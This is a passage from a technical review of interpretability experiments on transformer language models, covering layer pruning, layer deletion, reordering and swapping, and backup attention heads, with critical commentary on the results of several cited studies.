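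$$\text{BI}_l = \sum_t \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{(t)}, h_{l+1}^{(t)}\big)\Big)$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens of some sample text. A layer with a low score hardly turns the residual stream, so it is a candidate for removal. Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), applied the idea to a contiguous block of layers, comparing the stream where it enters the block with the stream where it leaves. A cruder method just removes layers from the end.

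Block Influence measures how much a layer changes the stream, not whether the change matters. Suppose a layer writes "spider" to the stream as a vector orthogonal to the stream and a tenth as long. The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is then $1/\sqrt{1.01} \approx 0.995$, so the token contributes only 0.005 to the score, even if the answer depends on that vector. For small orthogonal updates, each token's contribution is about half the squared ratio of the update's length to the stream's, so the same update contributes a quarter as much when the stream is twice as long.

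Pruning by such scores works rather well on multiple-choice tests. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier work, including both of these studies, models kept over 80% of their accuracy after losing 20–25% of their layers. In the same studies, the pruned models did much worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that the model must answer with a written solution.

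Most pruning studies retrain the model briefly after removing layers. Shrestha and colleagues tested how much performance this can recover on a single 80 GB graphics processor. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each pruned model on answers written by the intact model. For Llama-3.1-8B, pruned by Block Influence, retraining brought multiple-choice accuracy back to 91.4% of the original on average. On tests that require written answers (mathematics, code and summaries), performance reached only 63.4% of the original.

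These two percentages aren't quite comparable, because random answers score well above zero on multiple-choice tests but close to zero on GSM8K. If a model scores 80% on a two-option test before pruning and answers at random afterwards, it will still score 50% on average, which counts as 62.5% retention. Two of the seven multiple-choice tests here have two options and most of the others have four, so retention on them overstates how much of the model's ability survives pruning.

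In the most favourable setting, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, but the pruned models still scored well below the intact ones on GSM8K. Llama rose from 0.9% to at best 51.5%, against 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, against 89.4%, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, against 46.1%. Reinforcement learning on top of the general retraining added little.

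Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a public model that Nvidia researchers made by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After further training on self-generated answers, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. This is weaker evidence, because the Nvidia researchers report better results after training stages that the public version lacks. Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

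Retraining after deletion makes it harder to tell where a computation happens in the original network. It changes the remaining layers, so a recovered skill may sit in layers that had no part in it before. Testing the original network therefore requires deleting layers without retraining.

### One layer can be enough to break arithmetic

Shrestha and colleagues also deleted one layer at a time, without retraining, from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then had the models write answers to GSM8K, HumanEval+ (short programming tasks with automatic tests) and XSUM (one-sentence summaries of news articles). Deleting some layers made almost no difference, including several early ones in Qwen and several deep ones in Llama. Deleting others caused sharp drops on GSM8K and HumanEval+, at depths that varied with the model and the task. Summaries held up well except where a deletion garbled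 the model's text in general.

Shrestha and colleagues counted repeated four-word sequences to check whether the damaged models scored worse because they got stuck repeating themselves. Heavy repetition did coincide with a drop in scores when they deleted layer 2 of Qwen. But the text stayed largely fluent near the layers whose deletion sharply lowered Qwen's and Llama's mathematics and code scores. Without layer 24, Mistral kept producing repetitive text after giving a valid answer, and its task scores didn't fall.

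Some of the fluent but wrong answers contained simple arithmetic mistakes. One pruned model correctly worked out that Gary has 32 chickens, but then computed 32 × 6 as 364 (it is 192) and 364 × 7 as 2448 (it is 2548).

One experiment tested arithmetic separately from writing by using 200 prompts of the form "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", all with single-digit answers, and examining only the first token of the output. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both the probability of the correct digit and the share of prompts on which that digit was the most likely token. Errors in writing long answers therefore don't fully explain the drop in performance.

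Deleting a quarter of the layers cut accuracy on this test to 29% on average across the models, and here too retraining left it well below the original. Minitron fell from its original model's 58% to 13%, close to what guessing among ten digits would give, and its long retraining didn't restore the skill.

Code generation failed in a similar way. Without layer 23, Qwen mismatched brackets much more often, such as by closing a square bracket with a round one. Mistral sometimes corrupted the marker that the test program uses to find the start of the code, so a correct program could still fail. A low score on a generation test can therefore come from a trivial formatting error.

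Why would deletion spare summaries and multiple-choice tests but not these? Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the former depend less on specialized abilities.

### The same questions, scored differently

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and used three methods to score the models on the same questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Two of the methods compare the probabilities that the model gives to the available answers. In the third, the model writes until it has produced an answer.

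Under the two probability methods, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write out their answers, deleting middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops in performance. The questions were the same, so the deleted layers can't have held all the relevant knowledge. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long stretches of text. That is plausible, but part of the difference could come from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.

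Tasks differed as well. These results are all for Llama-3.1-8B with probability scoring:

| Test | What the model must do | Largest drop from one deletion | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | pick the sensible end of a story | about 0.3 (0.5 with a second scoring rule) | early layers only |
| MathQA | pick the answer to a mathematics problem | about 0.06 (0.08) | early layers, some loss in the middle |
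| Key-value retrieval | look up an item in a list | about 0.8 | first few layers only |

On GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution, deleting just layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy, with drops reaching 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. In layer 35, the last one, removing a single attention head lowered accuracy by about 0.6 for certain heads but made little difference for most.

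MathQA and GSM8K both test mathematics, but the largest drop on GSM8K is several times the largest drop on MathQA. This suggests that the form of the answer matters as much as the subject. The comparison is imperfect, because the two drops come from different models and a multiple-choice score, like MathQA's, can't fall much below guessing.

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers while reasoning relies on deep ones. Their own results qualify the claim about retrieval, since Llama-1 7B, an older model, also lost retrieval accuracy when they deleted layers 8 and 10. The claim about reasoning fits Qwen better than Llama. When they prompted Llama-3.1-8B to reason step by step on GSM8K, the worst drops, 0.6 or more, came from deleting shallow and middle layers. A version of the same model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, was slightly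 more robust to deletions in its deeper layers but had the same weakness in its earlier ones. It is therefore not safe to generalize from these experiments that reasoning relies on deep layers, even across two models of about the same size.

### Why writing an answer is less forgiving

On a four-option multiple-choice question, the right option only has to keep the highest score, even by a small margin. A deletion that raises the logit of an irrelevant word doesn't affect the answer, because only the four options are compared. When a model writes freely, it has to score an acceptable token above the rest of the vocabulary.

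It also has to do so many times in a row. Suppose that a deletion gives every token an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the answer. The share of 200-token answers without such a mistake is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

so about 13% of answers come through, while a test that looks at a single token would show a loss of 1%. Even an error rate of 0.35% per token is enough to spoil half of the answers.

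Real errors aren't independent, and many of them do no harm. A model can sometimes correct a mistake or reach the same result in different words. But an error can also cause more errors, because the model takes its own output as input. If it writes 364 by mistake, it multiplies 364 in the next line. Perplexity tests and Lad and colleagues' comparison of predictions exclude this effect by design, because they give the model the true preceding text at every position, however badly the model predicted it.

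Accumulated errors can't be the full explanation, because deleting a single layer also hurts Llama on arithmetic with one-token answers. The two effects would reinforce each other, since a GSM8K solution needs several correct sums. If a model gets each sum right 80% of the time, independently, it will complete a chain of four only 41% of the time.

### Sudden collapse in pruned models

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't decline gently for ever either. As researchers prune more layers it tends to hold up for a while and then collapse. Shi and colleagues looked for the reason in Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B. They applied the logit lens after every layer and computed what they call the decision margin,

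$$\text{DM}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,c} - \max_{j \neq c} z_{i,j}\Big)$$

which is the logit of the correct option $c$ minus that of its strongest competitor, averaged over $N$ questions. In most cases the margin was negative in the earlier layers, crossed zero quite abruptly and stayed positive. The crossing came at layer 18 of Llama3-8B, 19 of Llama2-7B and 30 of Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before it the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase.

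They then pruned one layer at a time, recomputing Block Influence after each removal. This removed layers from the decisive phase first, and accuracy held up. Accuracy collapsed when the pruning reached the silent phase, and from then on the margin stayed negative through to the output. The collapse came sooner in models with a late crossing. Across models and tasks, the correlation between the crossing layer and the tolerable amount of pruning was −0.96, although with three models that figure rests on little independent evidence.

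Fine-tuning could partly restore a positive margin in Llama3-8B after 12 of its 32 layers were deleted, but not after 13.

This does not prove that the model "decides" at layer 18, for two reasons. First, the logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable in the output format, which may be later than when the model has computed it. Second, in the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, the lens nearly always gave the same option whatever the question was. Shi and colleagues interpret this as an internal bias that the model has not yet overcome, but Belrose and colleagues had already found that the logit lens itself systematically favours some tokens at intermediate layers, so the bias may come from the lens.

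The other problem is that the pruning procedure removes late layers first. By the time it gets to the early ones, a large part of the model is already missing, so the collapse could come from the number of deletions and not from which phase they hit. Deletions of one or two layers from an otherwise intact Llama3-8B are more telling (accuracy in per cent):

| Test | 17 | 18 | 19 | 17 and 18 | 18 and 19 |
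|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 72.3 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 84.7 | 91.2 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 80.4 |
| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 65.0 | 71.9 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 61.4 | 64.7 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
| PIQA | 80.6 | 80.9 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| BoolQ | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

Layer 17 clearly matters more than layer 19 on the first four tests, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the layers around the crossing are a bottleneck for forming a decision. On the last three tests layer 17 is no more important than its neighbours. Those are the tests with two options, while the first four normally have four. So layer 17 may do something that choosing among four options requires, and calling it the place where decisions form seems too general. (WinoGrande can't tell us much, since all its scores are close to the 50%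 that guessing would give.)

Shi and colleagues also compared the hidden states of intact and pruned models. With half its layers removed, Llama3-8B lost its accuracy, but its final hidden states, averaged over tokens, still most resembled those at layer 24 of the intact model. At the single position where the answer has to appear, they most resembled those at layer 9. This also counts against choosing layers by Block Influence, because that score sums over all tokens and can easily miss a change at the answer position.

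### How tolerance changes during training

All of these studies tested finished models. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested five models at five points during training: OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, SmolLM2 1.7B and Pythia 1.4B. They deleted each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and counted how often the most probable next token changed over 4,608 positions in ordinary text. For three of the models, they also did this with mathematical text and code.

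The ranking of layers by importance was fairly stable, with a median rank correlation of 0.906 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.675 between the first and last. The sizes of the effects changed much more. The 20% of layers that changed most accounted for a median of 65.5% of the total change, and they tended to be the same layers for prose, mathematics and code.

Littwin and Wolf's theory suggests that networks should become less tolerant of deletion as training goes on, and four of the five models did. In OLMo-2 1B, for example, a deletion changed an average of 24.3% of top predictions early in training and 26.7% at the end. OLMo-2 7B became more tolerant, with the figure falling from 14.6% to 13.1%. In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, Tao and colleagues compared six separate training runs, and the figure rose in every one, from 29.0% to 36.9% on average.

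Deleting a layer can do more damage because the layer was contributing more or because the rest of the network has become more sensitive. To separate these explanations, Tao and colleagues measured the size of the missing update relative to the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, it grew from 0.39 to 0.59 between the two checkpoints. They then shrank the updates so that both checkpoints received a disturbance of the same relative size. The later network responded slightly less than the earlier one, so the growing damage coincided with larger contributions from the layers. For the smallest disturbances, however, the later network was more sensitive.

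In OLMo-2 7B, the missing update stayed at about 0.39 of the stream. This also suggests that the updates in real transformers are not small, which agrees with the Jacobian norms that Garcia measured.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether later layers specifically counteract a deletion. If they do, the disturbance left by a missing update should shrink more on its way to the output than other disturbances of the same size. At the end of training, it shrank slightly more than random disturbances but slightly less than those made with missing updates taken from other positions in the text. This didn't meet their preset criterion, which required it to shrink more than both. The test covered three layers of a small model, and it wouldn't detect a later layer that restores the right token's logit while the rest of the stream stays disturbed. Still, it shows that a network can tolerate a missing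 layer without any sign that later layers respond specifically to the deletion.

### Reading a tolerated deletion

When a model still answers correctly without a layer, the remaining layers are sufficient for that answer on that test, but the deleted layer may still have been contributing in the intact model. Shi and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge show why. The model scores 81.7% without layer 18 and 82.7% without layer 19, so each layer looks dispensable on its own, but it scores only 65.7% with both removed. If the two losses simply added up, the intact model would have to score about 99%, which is higher than a model of this kind plausibly reaches.

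So each layer matters a lot once the other is gone. The two layers may be redundant, or layer 19 may react to the other layer's deletion. But each deletion might also just shrink the right answer's lead, so that another option gets ahead only when both layers are deleted. The logit difference could rule out this last explanation, because it would measure how much each deletion shrinks the lead on its own.

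A large drop in performance shows that later layers depend on something in the deleted layer's output. This might be a specific result, such as "spider", or just the general form of vector that the later layers encountered in training. The drop from deleting the first layer probably has the second explanation. A specific contribution is more likely when a deletion breaks one skill and leaves others intact, as when a model loses arithmetic but still writes fluently. Even then, the layer may only pass on or reshape a result from an earlier layer, so the computation can depend on the deleted layer without taking place there.

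## Experiments that reorder, replace or parallelize layers

Deleting a layer removes its contribution, so deletion can't show whether the layer has to run at a particular depth. To test this, researchers reorder the layers or replace one with another. Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers and found that swaps in the middle of the stack did less harm than deletions. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, which compares the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who each add a few strokes to a canvas and pass it on. If all the painters can understand each other's work, the picture should survive a missing painter or a change of order.

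### Six ways to rearrange the middle layers

The main experiments used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that processes text in both directions. Sun and colleagues altered a group of layers around the centre of the stack, gradually enlarged the group, and ran the first and last layers as usual. They didn't retrain Llama. The standard evaluation for BERT includes some fine-tuning, so BERT could adapt to the changes, but they also ran a version that trained only an added output layer.

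The table lists the six variants from most to least harmful for Llama2-7B:

| Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Middle repeat | the centre layer runs once in place of each of them |
| Skip | none of them runs |
| Parallel | all run on the same input, and the model averages their outputs |
| Reverse | they run in the opposite order |
| Random order | they run in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
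| Looped parallel | the parallel step runs three times in a row |

Middle repeat quickly reduced Llama's score to chance, while the other variants lowered it gradually as the group grew. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

Llama's score here is the median of five test scores, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model's performance. This median changes little however low the two worst scores fall. In most variants, scores fell fastest on GSM8K and ARC (science exam questions), so the median's gradual decline mainly reflects the other three tests.

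Random order did less damage than reversal. Sun and colleagues point out that a reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, whereas a shuffle leaves some pairs (half, on average) in the right order. Reversal should therefore be worse if the error from a reordering is roughly a sum over reversed pairs. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that shuffling did more damage in models that make predictions from tables of data. Across 60 datasets, accuracy fell from 0.806 to 0.650 when the layers were shuffled, but only to 0.682 when they were reversed. Unlike a shuffle, a reversal keeps neighbouring layers next to each other, which may matter more in some networks than the number of reversed pairs.

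### A shared format for the middle layers

A shuffled model can work only if its middle layers can use a residual stream that comes from the wrong layer. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation space, so that a given direction in the stream has about the same meaning in all of them. They also measured the cosine similarity between hidden states at different layers. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, the states formed separate groups for the first layer, the next three, the middle layers and the last one or two.

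The similarity measurement is weak evidence by itself because the residual stream is a running sum. Its value after layer 15 resembles its value after layer 14 whether or not the two layers use the same format. Sun and colleagues rely more on the fact that the layers with similar states are also the ones that can be skipped or switched with little harm to performance.

The shared format has fairly sharp limits in some models. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped and repeated runs of layers in a 36-layer language model. Accuracy collapsed whenever a run included layers from both sides of layer 6, but skipping layers beyond layer 25 made little difference. The experiment used one model and one benchmark, and the paper calls the result correlational. Garcia found a similar weak spot in Qwen3-8B, which also has 36 layers. Deleting layer 6 raised perplexity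 by 73.9%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17.

### Why repeating a layer is worse than skipping it

Running the centre layer in place of the other middle layers did more damage than leaving them out, so the middle layers do not all do the same job. A rough calculation shows how repeating a layer can be worse than skipping layers.

Suppose that $m$ middle layers each add an update $f_i$ to the stream, and that an update hardly depends on the updates before it. The intact group then adds $f_1 + \dots + f_m$. Any reordering adds the same sum, so it causes no error at this level of approximation. Skipping the group adds nothing, and repeating the centre layer $c$ adds $m f_c$. The errors are

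$$\text{skip: } \Big\|\sum_i f_i\Big\| \qquad\qquad \text{repeat: } \Big\|m f_c - \sum_i f_i\Big\|$$

If the $m$ updates all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, the error is $\sqrt{m}$ for skipping and $\sqrt{m(m-1)}$ for repeating. For nine layers, these errors are 3 and about 8.5. If the nine updates were identical, skipping would cause an error of 9 and repeating would cause none.

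Sun and colleagues looked for a more direct explanation in the hidden states. When they skipped five middle layers, the states at the remaining layers resembled each other in about the same pattern as in the intact model. When they repeated the centre layer instead, the states became less similar, and their variance behaved abnormally in the last two layers. The researchers concluded that repetition pushes the hidden states out of the format that later layers can use. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated the last block of an image network.

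So the middle layers share a format but don't all do the same thing. It is harder to tell how different they are, because repeating a layer multiplies small differences. If the centre layer's update differs from the group's average by a tenth of an update's length, nine copies produce an error of 0.9 of an update's length. The experiment also used only the centre layer as the substitute, so two adjacent layers could still be near-duplicates.

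### Parallel layers and the size of their update

In the parallel variant, every layer in the group runs, but no layer can use another's result. This would be a good test of whether the layers have to build on each other, except that averaging also makes their joint update smaller. If each layer turns the stream $h$ into $h + f_i(h)$ and the model averages these outputs, the result is

$$h + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)$$

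which contains only $1/m$ of the summed update. With many layers in parallel, this is not far from skipping them.

Averaging the parallel layers' updates shrinks the total update, which may explain two of the findings. Sun and colleagues call it curious that parallel layers did worse than reversed ones, but reversing the layers keeps the full sum of updates. They also found that looping the parallel step helped, and that the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, except when nearly the whole model was parallelized. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have supplied a suitable input. But running the step once for each parallel layer would also restore roughly the full sum, so the smaller update could explain the same pattern. Adding the updates instead of averaging them would help to separate the two explanations.

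### Steeper losses on mathematics and science questions

Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell faster than scores on the other tests in most variants, including skip, reverse and parallel. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every test except GSM8K. Scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, fell less. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning depends more on layer order than common sense does, and that some order-dependent reasoning happens within a single pass.

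Errors can accumulate over the many tokens of a written GSM8K solution, but that can't explain the drop on ARC, which is multiple-choice like HellaSwag and WinoGrande. A more serious problem is that ARC and GSM8K scores also fell fastest when the layers were skipped, so these tests may just be more fragile under any intervention. Showing that they depend on order in particular would require comparing, on each test, the drop in score from reversing a group of layers with the drop from skipping the same group.

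In one example from Sun and colleagues, Llama2-7B with parallel layers had to find the total cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right multiplications but wrote that 16.50 × 3 is 50.50 (it is 49.50) and that 42 × 3 is 142 (it is 126). Shrestha and colleagues found the same kind of mistake after deleting layers. Such mistakes fit the idea that a calculation needs several layers to run one after another, although a single example can't establish that.

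### Replacement and interchange

Garcia's single-author preprint *No Free Swap* distinguishes between replacement, whether one layer can stand in for another, and interchange, whether it matters which of the two runs first. To test replacement, Garcia copies the weights of layer $j$ into the slot of layer $i$, so that layer $j$ runs twice and layer $i$ not at all. To test interchange, he swaps the two layers, so that both still run once.

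Both distances use the KL divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities $P$ and the altered model's, averaged over a set of prompts $x$:

$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{i \leftarrow j})\big],\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{j \leftarrow i})\big]\Big)$$

$$d_{\text{inter}}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_{i \leftrightarrow j})\big]$$

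Replacement has two directions, and the maximum takes the worse one.

Suppose one layer turns "webs" into "spider" and the next turns "cold" into "hot". Their order doesn't matter, so the interchange distance is close to zero. But neither layer can replace the other, so the replacement distance is large. If the second layer instead turns "spider" into "eight", both distances are large on the spider prompt. If the two layers do the same thing, both distances are small.

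Garcia's results differ a good deal between models:

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of layers tested | all 276 | 31 (adjacent) | 102 (up to three apart) |
| Replacement distance below 0.10 | 98 pairs | 27 pairs | none |
| Smallest replacement distance | 0.036 (layers 4, 5) | 0.005 (11, 12) | 0.171 (15, 17) |
| Smallest interchange distance | about 0.036 | 0.001 (25, 26) | 0.056 (25, 26) |
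| Smallest reported rise in perplexity from deleting one layer | 5.1% | 9.2% | 2.5% |

In GPT-2 Medium, the replacement and interchange tests roughly agree. They disagree in Qwen3-8B, where 18 pairs of layers have an interchange distance below 0.10 but none has a replacement distance that low. For layers 25 and 26, the replacement distance is 0.334 and the interchange distance is 0.056. Llama-3.1-8B has low values on both tests, with a lower value for interchange in every pair.

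Converting the last row of the table to nats, the unit of the KL divergence with natural logarithms, makes it easier to compare with the other rows. In Llama, deleting layer 11 raises the average loss by about 0.09 nats, while running a copy of layer 12 in its place gives a replacement distance of at most 0.005 nats. The texts and measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two layers do similar work that the model needs. In Qwen, deleting layer 17 raises the loss by about 0.025 nats, much less than the replacement distance of any pair. There, as in the experiment with the repeated centre layer, applying the wrong update seems to do more harm than skipping the update.

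These are averages, and the divergence can be much larger on individual prompts. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, the closest pair in that model, the largest divergence on a single prompt was 0.25, about seven times the mean. So a low average distance doesn't rule out a serious loss on the few prompts that depend on these two layers keeping their original roles.

### Does either test find layers that a model can spare?

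Garcia used both distances to choose layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting three layers raised perplexity by 10.2% when he chose them by interchange and by 48.1% when he chose them by replacement. The 10.2% comes from the better of two ways of applying the interchange scores, and the other gave 15.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B the results were nearly equal, at 40.3% for interchange and 39.1% for replacement.

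Deleting three randomly chosen layers caused 17.2% degradation in Qwen, much less than deleting three layers chosen by replacement. In Llama, random deletion caused 40.4% degradation, not appreciably more than either method. With five layers deleted from Llama, both methods did better than random choice, causing about 85% degradation compared with 142%.

The reasoning for using interchange to guide pruning also has a gap, because two layers can contribute independently and both be necessary, as the layers for "spider" and "hot" are. Garcia argues that if two layers can change places, each contributes independently of the other, so deleting the weaker one should do limited harm. In a separate check on Qwen, replacement distances tracked the damage from single deletions better (rank correlation 0.78) than interchange distances did (0.62). Garcia presents the link between interchange and safe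 deletion as an empirical finding, not a guarantee.

Whether two layers are "interchangeable" therefore depends on the test. Layers 11 and 12 of Llama can replace each other, but deleting layer 11 hurts performance substantially. Swapping layers 25 and 26 of Qwen hurts performance only modestly, even though neither layer replaces the other well. When Garcia merged layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium by averaging their weights, perplexity rose by 677%, whereas deleting layer 5 raised it by only 5.1%. Two layers can compute similar functions with differently arranged weights, in which case averaging the weights destroys both functions.

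### How the gap grows during training

Garcia measured adjacent layers in two Pythia models at five points during training to see when the two tests' results start to diverge. The average gap (replacement distance minus interchange distance) grew from 0.035 to 0.263 in Pythia-410M and from 0.034 to 0.403 in Pythia-1.4B, though not steadily in the larger model. The gap would also grow if both distances increased by the same factor.

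A few pairs of adjacent layers account for much of the average gap. In the larger model, the median gap at the end of training was 0.067 and the largest was 2.36. Most adjacent layers in that model therefore gave similar results on both tests, but a minority had become hard to replace.

The preprint has two internal inconsistencies. It states that interchange never did more damage than replacement in any tested pair. Yet in small models that Garcia trained from scratch, the median ratio of interchange damage to replacement damage was below 1 for adjacent layers but 1.16 or 1.24 for layers three apart, depending on how the model encodes token positions. Ratios above 1 are plausible, since interchange puts two layers out of place and replacement only one. The GPT-2 Medium results for layers 4 and 5 are also inconsistent. The worse direction of replacement has a mean of 0.036, but the reported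 average of both directions is 0.001. That average should be at least 0.018, because neither value can be negative. The distinction between the tests doesn't depend on these figures, but the exact values need independent replication.

### Models that tolerate larger swaps

Growing a network during training can make it much more tolerant of having its layers reordered. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, compared a conventionally trained 24-layer language model with models grown this way. A grown model starts with a few layers. At intervals, the training program copies four layers from the middle, inserts the copy next to the original and continues training, so the two can diverge. The earlier MIDAS method copies a fixed group of four, while LIDAS, a variant by Kapl and colleagues, copies the four around the exact middle.

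Kapl and colleagues found that swapping single layers beyond the first few did little harm to either the conventional model or the grown ones. When they swapped longer runs of layers, the conventional model got worse quickly, while the grown models lost relatively little with runs of up to four. Swapping runs of eight layers from the middle reduced the conventional model to chance performance, but the grown models stayed above chance. Losses were larger on a test of tracking variable assignments than on predicting the last word of a passage.

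But layer order still mattered in the grown models. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt them far more than swapping two runs of four layers, especially when the reversed layers spanned the boundary between two copied groups. Reversals among later layers hurt the conventional model less. Growth seems to produce groups of layers that do similar work and whose internal order matters. In support of this, the MLP weights of different groups were similar in the grown models and had almost no similarity in the conventional one.

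The grown models were easier to rearrange than the conventional model, but they also made more use of their depth. On the variable-assignment test, the conventional model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also scored higher on mathematical word problems, at 16.1% (MIDAS) and 18.6% (LIDAS), against 13.8% for the conventional model.

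### Training with shuffled layers

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, trained for tolerance directly. They took two vision transformers, image classifiers with 12 layers each, and fine-tuned them with the layers in a new random order for every batch of images. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, accuracy changed as follows (in per cent):

| | Original order | Random order |
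|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16, shuffled fine-tuning | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| DeiT-B, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.2 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-B, shuffled fine-tuning | 76.6 | 66.6 |

Without the special training, shuffling the layers reduced both models to chance accuracy. Llama's performance declined gradually under random order, but the results are not fairly comparable because Sun and colleagues left the first and last layers in place, while Freiberger and colleagues shuffled all twelve.

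After training with shuffled layers, a layer's output depended on where it ran. In one version, Freiberger and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer's output, and it predicted the layer's current position with 99.99% accuracy. Giving the layers their position explicitly made little difference to the model's accuracy, so each layer's input evidently contains enough information about depth. Layers also tended to contribute less when they ran far from their original position. The model may therefore tolerate shuffling partly because displaced layers add little, which would make shuffling them partly equivalent to skipping them.

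### A model without a fixed order

Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, built a language model in which only the first and last layers have fixed positions. At each step between them, a small routing network scores every layer in a shared library, and the highest-scoring layer runs next. A layer can run several times or not at all, and different stretches of text can pass through different sequences of layers. With one billion parameters, the model performed about as well on most benchmarks as conventional models trained with the same amount of computation.

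Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether the route affects how the model solves a problem. They trained models on mazes with solutions from five search algorithms, with each solution written as a list of visited cells. During training, only the router received the label specifying which algorithm to use. For each algorithm, they worked out a typical route, then removed the label and forced the model along that route on new mazes. The model followed the matching algorithm nearly 100% of the time. The same experiment worked for five ways of solving sudoku.

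This shows that the choice and arrangement of layers can determine a model's procedure, but not that order alone does, because a route also fixes which layers run, how often, and how strongly each one contributes. The rest of the network had no access to the label, so training had to pass the information through the route, and nothing in an ordinary transformer forces this. Each layer in the library also computes a slightly different function at different depths, since the model applies a learned scale and shift that depends on the step. In such a model, knowing which layer computes "spider" would not be enough to tell at what depth the computation happens, because the same layer may run at step 3 for one stretch of text and at step 12 for another.

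## Experiments that ablate single heads and sublayers

Layer-deletion experiments usually measure only how much the output changes. Measuring compensation also requires knowing how much the removed part was contributing. Studies of single heads and sublayers can compare the two, because researchers first compute a part's direct effect and then measure how much of that effect the model loses when the part is removed.

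### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) reported the first clear case of compensation. They tried to explain how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. On prompts built from 15 templates, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

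In Wang and colleagues' explanation, one set of heads detects that "John" occurs twice. A second set, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), uses this information to steer attention away from "John". The name-mover heads, acting at the last position, then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

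Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name belongs in the gap but preserves the information that a name belongs there.

They measured direct effects again in the ablated model and found that other heads were now supplying the name. They called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured the subject's name. The term "backup head" therefore describes how a head responds to an ablation, and we can infer little from it about what the head does in the intact model.

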